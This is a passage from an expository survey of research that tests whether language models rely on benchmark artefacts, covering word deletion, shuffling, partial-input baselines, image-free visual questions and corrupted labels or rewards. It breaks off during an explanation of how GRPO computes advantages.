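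Talman and colleagues inferred from the larger losses that ANLI contains fewer artefacts than MNLI and is the better test of reasoning. But people wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so they would have avoided the cues those models use, and RoBERTa should find few cues once the nouns are deleted. The larger losses confirm that the collection method worked against this family of models. A different model might still find cues that RoBERTa missed, and the pairs that fooled RoBERTa do not necessarily require reasoning.

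Deletion also removed far more words from ANLI, whose premises are short passages, many of them from Wikipedia. Removing the nouns took about 28 words out of each round 1 pair, compared with about 8 in MNLI. Deleting numerals lowered the score by 15.1 points on round 1 and 2.0 on MNLI, but a round 1 pair contains about eight times as many numerals. Much of the difference between the two datasets could therefore come from the number of words deleted.

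The two datasets were also tested with different models. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) used the same model for both, fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on MNLI and testing it on each dataset with the words of each sentence shuffled. For pairs the model had labelled correctly when intact, it labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly in MNLI and between 39% and 48% in ANLI. So the gap isn't just a difference between BERT and RoBERTa. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, that the cues RoBERTa can use in damaged text are weaker in ANLI.

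### The same test on other tasks

MNLI is one of nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was the main benchmark for models like BERT. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the deletions to eight of these tasks. They ran 192 experiments on RoBERTa-base, covering eight word classes and the three ways of damaging the data for each task. The table shows the results on six of the tasks when they deleted nouns from the test data only. The floor is the accuracy of a model that always gives the most common label, except for MNLI, where it is a third.

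| Task | Intact | Without nouns | Floor | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 94.6% | 87.3% | 50.9% | 83% |
| MNLI: inference | 87.9% | 72.9% | 33.3% | 72% |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 88.7% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 69% |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 92.6% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 49% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 91.3% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 33% |
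| RTE: inference, a small dataset | 70.0% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 6% |

Talman and colleagues conclude that most GLUE tasks don't require a model to understand the sentences. Their results for deleting verbs support this better than their results for deleting nouns. Without verbs, RoBERTa kept between 75% and 88% of its accuracy above the floor on all six tasks, but without nouns it lost at least half of that accuracy on three of them. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, either deletion greatly reduced performance, as expected, because deleting words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical.

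One of the largest drops in accuracy probably comes from a failed training run. After fine-tuning on RTE with the nouns removed, RoBERTa scored 47.29% on both intact and damaged test pairs. Of the 277 test pairs, 131 (47.29%) are labelled "not entailment", so the model had almost certainly learned to give that answer every time. RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs, and fine-tuning on so little data sometimes fails, so the drop may have little to do with nouns.

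To find out what RoBERTa was using, the researchers looked for cues that remained after the deletions. In 76% of the MRPC pairs that it labelled correctly without nouns, the two sentences still contained words that a dictionary of paraphrases lists as equivalent. On SST-2, a list of positive and negative words correctly classified 383 of the 761 reviews that RoBERTa got right. When the researchers deleted the adjectives too, RoBERTa still got 672 of 872 reviews right, but the word list accounted for only 125 of them. The list may have missed some cues, or RoBERTa may have used combinations of words that are neutral individually. The 76% is also harder to interpret without the equivalent figure for the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong.

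They also tested whether RoBERTa could guess missing words, as it was pretrained to do. They replaced the first noun in each MRPC sentence with a gap marker. RoBERTa guessed the noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. In the main experiments nothing marked the gaps, so filling them in must have been harder. Guessing missing words may explain some of the accuracy that remained after words were deleted, especially for verbs, but probably not most of it.

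### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a sentence keeps its words but removes their order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on GLUE tasks. They selected test examples that each model had answered correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and guessing would give 50%.

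| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 89.4% | 79% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 68% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 68% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 66% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 51% |
| CoLA | 50.7% | 1% |

The often-quoted finding is that 75% to 90% of correct answers stay correct on five of the six tasks. These shares are lower when measured against a baseline of guessing, but they are still high for text without any grammar.

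The researchers also swapped two nouns, which leaves a sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning. One QNLI passage says how long a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme. RoBERTa predicted with 99% confidence that the passage also answers the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Across QNLI, 94% of correct answers stayed the same after such swaps. RoBERTa's answer about Phillips suggests that it made little use of who managed whom, though the answer isn't absurd, since a charitable reader might also guess what the garbled question was meant to ask.

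Pham and colleagues then examined RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on each of the others. In 15 of them, the strongest links ran between matching words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy on the intact QNLI examples from 100% to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% for 15 random heads. This is stronger evidence for the use of word overlap than Talman's comparison of test sets was against it, because it measures what happens when the model loses the ability to match words. However, the two results concern different tasks.

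ANLI was again more fragile. When Talman and colleagues shuffled its words, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.5% on round 1, and to 33.8% and 36.0% on the later rounds, all close to chance. Shuffling chunks of three words, which preserves some local order, left accuracy at 49.4% on round 1. Pham and colleagues found a milder effect with the same model, with 60% of correct answers on round 1 surviving. From a starting accuracy of 73.8%, that would leave at least about 44%, so the different measures can't explain the gap between the two results. The two teams may have shuffled different amounts of each pair.

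*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha and colleagues) shuffled the words of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways. RoBERTa-large gave the right label to at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of the pairs, compared with 90.6% accuracy on intact pairs. But finding the successful version requires knowing the right label in advance, and a program that guessed at random would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The average accuracy over all the shuffled versions is a fairer measure, and it works out at about 67% from the paper's reported numbers. By that measure, the model retains about 59% of its above-chance accuracy.

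They also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two NLI experts, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The researchers had picked only shuffled versions that RoBERTa got right, so its score was 100% by design and the comparison is unfair to the experts. The first expert scored well above chance, so shuffled pairs must contain quite a lot of information that a person can use.

Two training experiments suggest that how well a model does on shuffled text is largely separate from how much it relies on word order in intact text. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI while also training it to be as unsure as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs it labelled correctly in at least one shuffled order fell from 98% to 33%, but its accuracy on intact pairs stayed at about 91%. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words and then fine-tuned it on GLUE tasks. It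 became much more sensitive to shuffling, while its accuracy on intact text changed by no more than about a point. Both models could have learned to recognise shuffled text and still used the same word cues as before on intact text. The size of the drop in accuracy on shuffled text is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether a model reasons.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

All these models were pretrained on ordinary English. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed that advantage by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned it on intact sentences. One control model was pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, so that words from the same sentence no longer appeared together. Another was pretrained on intact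 text but without position embeddings, which encode where each word is in a sentence. The second column of scores is for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order.

| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Intact text | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled, with some four-word chunks kept together | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.7% |
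| Words drawn at random from the whole collection | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| Intact text, no position embeddings | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| No pretraining | 65.7% | 56.6% |

Pretraining on shuffled sentences achieved 83% of the improvement that normal pretraining gave over no pretraining on MNLI, and 87% on PAWS. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning can teach whatever the tasks require about word order.

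The shuffled model did nearly as well on GLUE as the model pretrained on intact text, but it was much worse at grammar. Given a sentence with its verb missing, it preferred the correct verb form, singular or plural, in 59% of cases, compared with 91% for the intact-text model and 50% for guessing.

In the table, the shuffled model scored 19 points higher on MNLI than the model without position embeddings. If word order in pretraining hardly matters, position embeddings should be useless to a model that reads shuffled text. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, attribute the gap to word-order information that leaked through the shuffling.

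Before RoBERTa reads a text, a program splits rarer words into pieces, so "shuffling" might become "shuff" and "ling". Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step. The invented sentence below shows how the leak then works.

1. Shuffling the words turns "she kept shuffling cards" into "cards shuffling she kept".
2. The program splits the words, and the model reads "cards, shuff, ling, she, kept". The two pieces are still side by side and in the right order.
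3. In pretraining, the model has to fill in hidden pieces. When "ling" is hidden, the best clue is the piece just before it, so the model learns to use its position embeddings to look at neighbouring positions.
4. In fine-tuning, the model reads intact sentences, where neighbouring words belong together, and it already has the habit of looking at neighbours.

If the researchers had split the words first and then shuffled the pieces, the model might have read "ling, cards, she, shuff, kept", and step 3 would have taught it much less.

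Some order survives by chance as well. In a random shuffle of *n* words, any two neighbouring words stay adjacent and in the same order with probability 1/*n*. On average, a 5-word sentence keeps a fifth of its neighbouring pairs, and a 25-word sentence keeps 4%. Sentence length can be another clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

To test whether order information had reached the model, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in an intact sentence from RoBERTa's internal representations of them. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the model pretrained on intact text, 72% for the shuffled model and 50% for the model without position embeddings. They also trained small models on text shuffled either before or after splitting, and the signs of order in the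 position embeddings were much weaker when the shuffling came after. This supports their account of the leak, but these models were too small for fine-tuning on GLUE, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shuffled model's 82.6% on MNLI depended on the leak.

Their other objection is that the benchmark's tasks rarely depend on word order. In the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs the word order to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a set of such problems from which its creators had filtered out easy cues, the shuffled model scored 55.7% and the intact one 62.9%. Guessing gives 50%, so the shuffled model kept 44% of the intact model's gain over guessing. On ReCoRD, a reading test with similar filtering, the shuffled model scored 61.1 and the intact one 73.5. The original result was thus due partly to the leak and partly to the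 choice of tasks.

### Models that can undo the damage

Shuffling a sentence removes its meaning only if nobody can put the words back in order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for the most likely order of a set of words. Starting from a random order, the program cuts the sentence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new version if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It repeats these steps until it finds no further improvement.

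They then tested BERT, fine-tuned on intact MNLI data, on three versions of the test set. It scored 83.7% on the intact sentences, 65.5% on the shuffled ones and 79.4% on those that the program had put back in order. The program had only the shuffled words and what GPT-2 had learned about English to work from, yet it recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy and raised the retained share from 64% to 91%. The shuffled words therefore still contained most of the information that BERT had lost, but in a form it could not use.

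Sinha and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that a model that reorders words can find only the most likely sentence, whereas grammar concerns the actual one. "The cat chased the mouse" is a good guess for those five words, but it is wrong if the original sentence was "The mouse chased the cat." The program did make such mistakes. When it reordered the words of a sentence about an essay by Mao Zedong that developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin, it attributed the essay to Marx and Lenin and the thesis to Mao. It also did worse on long sentences. But if most sentences in a benchmark describe the likely event, a model can get most of the labels right after shuffling by assuming that event. Doing so requires knowledge of the world, so it is misleading to call it an artefact.

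GPT-2 needed a separate search program to reorder the words, but later models can repair some kinds of damage by themselves. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside each word but kept the words in order, so that a news item began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, removed 95% of the errors from such sentences. When it answered questions about recent news from scrambled text, it kept 88% of the accuracy that the original text gave it over text with random letters. On algebra problems, scrambling the questions lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, but lowered the older GPT-3.5's from 53% to 30%.

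Recent reasoning models can also cope with shuffled words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to answer competition mathematics problems from damaged reasoning traces. They were right 62% to 90% of the time when the words were shuffled, but at most 3% of the time when each word was replaced by a random one. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words was as damaging as replacing them, leaving two of the models with 1% and 3%. The models evidently relied on whole words, so the distinction that Ravishankar and colleagues drew in 2022 matters for current models too. However, a trace can state its answer outright, so a model could get these scores without following the argument.

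A model can recover the meaning of scrambled text without restoring the exact word order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order. The models often explained what an expression meant but failed to put its words back in order.

There is also some evidence that models don't simply restore the original word order internally when they read shuffled text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how pairs of models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 when both models read the intact text, 0.44 when one read a paraphrase, 0.22 when one read the words in scrambled order, and 0.21 for a plain list of words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences were represented almost like intact ones, but the difference grew through the middle layers. So the models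 processed a scrambled sentence more like a list of words than like a sentence with its order restored. They could still answer well, because a list of words can be enough to guess what happened.

Before testing a model on shuffled words, an experimenter should ask it to restore the original text. If it can, a high score on the shuffled version is not evidence that it relies on artefacts. Replacing words with random ones avoids this problem because the model can't recover the original, but it also removes any cues in the words themselves. Swapping the nouns in a sentence keeps those cues but changes who did what. If the swap also changes the correct answer, a model that relies on the words alone will get it wrong.

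## Can models answer when part of the problem is missing?

A shuffled sentence still contains all of its words, so a capable model may be able to reconstruct it. Removing a whole part of the problem should prevent this. It should be impossible to label an NLI pair without its premise, or to answer a multiple-choice question from the answer options alone. Researchers call a model given only the remaining part a partial-input baseline. If it does well, something in that part must indicate the answer.

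To count as doing well, the model has to beat both chance and the share of the most frequent label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, a model that saw only the hypotheses scored 85.3% on ADD-1, a dataset with two labels, where guessing would score 50%. It got that score by giving every pair the most frequent label.

As with deleted words, researchers can train a model on partial problems to see how much the remaining parts reveal about the answers. They can also train a model normally and withhold part of the problem only at the test, to see how well it answers using cues it has already learned.

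### Hypotheses without premises

The two best-known studies of 2018 trained their models on hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines* used a neural network and covered ten datasets. Some of the results are below.

| Dataset | Classifier | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
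| SNLI | fastText | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | Neural network | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | fastText | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| SPR | Neural network | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SICK | Neural network | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The neural network did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains relative to that baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses themselves. In the SNLI sentences that the researchers counted, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and 93% of the hypotheses with "tall" were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues found that length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

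On SPR, the network even beat 80.6%, the best published score for a model that saw both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, or aware of an event. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Any reader could do the same without the premise by using knowledge of the world, which *Hypothesis Only Baselines* distinguishes from statistical quirks. FN+, another of the ten datasets, does have a statistical quirk. Its makers replaced words automatically, which often broke the grammar of the hypotheses that were not entailed. In a sample of hypotheses that the network correctly rejected, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly accepted.

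ANLI's hypotheses, which people wrote to fool a model, contain fewer clues to the label. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that RoBERTa trained on ANLI hypotheses alone scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds. With the premises as well, it scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0%. The premises added less than two points on the last two rounds, where the hypotheses alone could account for nearly all of RoBERTa's score above chance (one third). The large drops in RoBERTa's ANLI scores under word deletion are therefore weaker evidence that it had been reasoning about the pairs.

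### Single words

Gardner and colleagues tested a model on single words. Their statistical test had found that many words in SNLI occur slightly too often with one label, and they wanted to know whether normally trained models had learned these correlations. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. They gave each word, with no other text, to ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis.

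On average, ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. So ALBERT had learned the words' associations with labels, even for common words that don't seem to give the label away. Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

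Such cues are hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would create a new artefact, because the word would then appear mostly in the other two classes. Editing the examples can work, but Gardner and colleagues show that the edits should change the label about half of the time. Suppose that two thirds of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If editors reverse the verdict of every review but keep the word, two thirds of these reviews become negative, and the word predicts the label as strongly as before. If they reverse a random half of the reviews, the positive share becomes ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = ½.

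Two sets of existing edits fit this pattern. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits to a typical word changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost all the tilts disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the tilts stayed about as large as before.

### Passages without questions

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five reading tests after corrupting either the questions or the passages. They corrupted the questions by assigning them to passages at random. To corrupt the passages, they replaced them with random passages, or with random words that had the candidate answers scattered among them.

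| Test | Chance | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | about 30% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | about 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (score for word overlap) | near 0 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

These scores mean different things on different tests. In the Children's Book Test, the "question" is the next sentence of a story with one word missing, so a model can often guess the word from the sentence itself. That is a language skill, but it isn't reading comprehension. In Who-did-What, the answers are names of people in the news, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised facts about those people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing all names with codes.

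The full model can also be a poor standard of comparison. On one of the artificial bAbI tasks, the passage-only model scored 60% and the full model 39%. Questions can't make a task harder for a model that uses them properly, so the full model must have been badly trained. A partial-input score that matches the full score may therefore reflect a weak full model as much as an easy test.

### Options without the question

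Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the options may give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions held out from training. The last column shows the score's gain over chance as a share of the gap between chance and 100%.

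| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Share of the way to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a description continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions, no image either) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

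After allowing for chance, the options in MMLU-Pro give away more than those in MMLU, although the two benchmarks look equally leaky without that correction. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten, which was supposed to make guessing harder. But the added options are all wrong and all come from the same model, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. GoldenSwag filtered an older benchmark, HellaSwag, partly so that models would do worse when prompted with the options alone. After fine-tuning on the options, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

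Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro. It scored 41% after fine-tuning on the options and 23% when it was only prompted with them. The fine-tuned score shows that the options contain enough information for a model of this size to reach at least 41%. A different model might find cues that this one missed, so a partial-input model's failure does not prove that a dataset is clean. The prompted score shows what the model could do with the options without practice. Fine-tuning on options teaches a model few new facts about physics or law, so most of the 18-point difference probably comes from regularities of MMLU-Pro itself.

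Neither figure shows how Qwen3-4B answers when it has the question. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can pick the odd one out may never need to do so when it can read the question. They object to the multiple-choice format because it tests whether a model can separate a right answer from wrong ones, when the skill of interest is producing an answer.

### Artefacts or inference?

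Normally trained models also beat chance when they see only the answer options, and researchers disagree about what this means. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks with four options per question. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter, and Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. They then tested three explanations for these results.

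To test the first explanation, memorisation, they gave the models each question with the right answer printed as all four options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat guessing. The models hardly ever did. This rules out remembered letters, but a model that remembered the wording of the right answer would do no better than guessing here and still do well on the real options. Asking a model to complete truncated test questions is a more direct check for contamination.

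The models were also shown one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC's science questions and on MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options, which suggests that they relied on cues within each option on that dataset.

In the final test, Llama 2 wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. Among 50 ARC cases where this led to the right answer, 43 of the invented questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. When it led to a wrong answer, none of the invented questions had the same meaning as the original. Working out a missing question does involve reasoning, but at that rate it can explain only part of the score.

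Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, revisited the problem with 12 newer models that could write out their reasoning. All of them scored well above chance when they saw the answer options without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering improved this options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it improved accuracy in at least 25 when the models also had the question. The researchers read 180 of the options-only reasoning traces for ARC, from three of the models, and found five strategies.

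| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders don't eat grass, and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

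They argue that only the last strategy is a clear problem, because the others use the skills the questions were meant to test, or more demanding ones. On ARC, shallow cues were also associated with roughly half the odds of a correct answer. When a model inferred the missing question and chose the correct answer, its question matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

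The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model picked the right option from some cue and then generated a question to fit it, that question would also tend to match the original, whereas one generated to fit a wrong option would not. In the same paper's regression, traces that inferred a question were no more likely to end in a right answer than traces that didn't, which gives this explanation some support.

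The argument depends on whether the traces reflect how the models chose their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without a trace. GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted something odd among the options, such as "banana" or a duplicate, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. These checks show that the traces and answers agree, but not that the models used no other cues, so Balepur and colleagues call the traces "soft evidence".

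Changing the options is a better test of a suspected cue. One ARC question asks which of these best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, and Gemini switched to the glass bottle. This is one example, but the same method would work on a whole benchmark.

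Both sides are probably right about part of the score. The options contain regularities that a model can learn, as the fine-tuning experiment shows, and also facts that would help a well-informed person guess the answer. Either way, a high score on questions that can be answered from the options is poor evidence that a model understood the questions. On ARC and MMLU, however, the models did far better with the questions than without them, so they were not answering from the options alone.

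### Image questions without the image

Models that accept images often answer questions about images they were not given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph without attaching the photograph, and it answered that there were ninety-eight people. All the leading models they tested confidently described missing images, on average more than 60% of the time. This is another reason to be careful with traces, because they can describe evidence that does not exist.

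They also gave four models six standard benchmarks without the images and reported that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They divided the score without images by the score with them and did not correct for chance. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 65% with the images could guess at random without them, score 50%, and still be counted as keeping 77% of its accuracy. For two of the models, the table uses the counts they give to compare their measure with the share of above-chance accuracy retained.

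| Benchmark and chance level | Model | With images | Without | Simple ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
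| MicroVQA, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares are still large for questions that are supposed to require an image. But they don't support the claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images, and adding them raised its score by almost 37 points.

The wording of the request also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three of these benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model reasons differently when it behaves as though there were an image. The warning may instead have made it more cautious. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked for a separate "imagined image" mechanism in the models' internal activity and found evidence for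 it on only one of three benchmarks, a set of radiology questions. On the other two, its detectors were probably responding to cues in the text. Whatever the cause, telling a model that the image is missing may lead a test to understate how much the model can do without it.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat all the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's answers can be predicted from the text of its questions. We can't infer that the leading models ignore X-rays, because neither they nor the radiologists had learned from 100,000 questions of the same kind.

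Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training may do little to discourage a model from ignoring images. Training reduces a loss that measures how surprised the model is by the right answer. With *A* for the answer, *Q* for the question and *V* for the image, the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them by

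H(*A*|*Q*) − H(*A*|*Q*, *V*),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that the image always settles a yes/no question, but the wording already makes one answer 95% likely. Ignoring the image then costs only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording were no help. In the ten kinds of image question they studied, the image raised accuracy by anything from 1 to 77 percentage points, so the incentive to look must vary enormously.

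One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image, but this can introduce new errors. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was about three quarters of each benchmark. Random guessing alone would remove 58% of four-option questions, since the chance that at least one of three independent guesses is correct is 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58. The filter also keeps questions whose wording misled all three models. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. It may have been repeating the wrong guesses that had kept those questions in the benchmark.

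*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the role of luck by having five models answer each question eight times without the images. It removed a question only if more than half of the answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This still removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions in 18 benchmarks. Average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has university-level questions. Most questions in both benchmarks have four options.

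Some newer benchmarks do depend on their images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% on its questions without the images. On *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored from 57% to 94% with the images but 49% to 60% without them. The differences between the models' scores therefore came mostly from how well they used the images, even though they could answer about half of the questions without them.

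## Do models need correct answers or rewards to improve?

The experiments described so far corrupted the problems. Researchers can also leave the problems intact and corrupt the training signal, by attaching wrong answers or rewarding the model's attempts at random.

### Random labels and random examples

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard image networks still learned all 50,000 labels, but they classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, which is chance level. Because networks can memorise arbitrary labels, a corruption test has to measure accuracy on new examples with correct labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks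 learn simple patterns before they start to memorise.

Language models at first seemed to need correct labels even less. A prompt can include a few worked examples, which show the model the task without changing its weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in such examples with labels chosen at random from the possible ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than about 5 points. The examples still showed what the texts looked like, which labels existed and how to lay out an answer.

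Later work limited this finding. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks and models. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels, so that every positive film review in the prompt was labelled negative. The reversal mostly had little effect on small models, but the largest ones followed it and scored well below chance on the true labels. Large models evidently use the labels, and reversing them tests this much better than randomising them, because with only two possible labels, half of the random ones are right by chance.

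### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces the label as the training signal. Most experiments with spurious rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
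3. GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group to calculate the attempt's "advantage".
4. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

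GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage. The token contributes the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A to the quantity that training maximises, where clip(ρ) is ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, a positive advantage has no further effect once the token's probability has risen by 20%.

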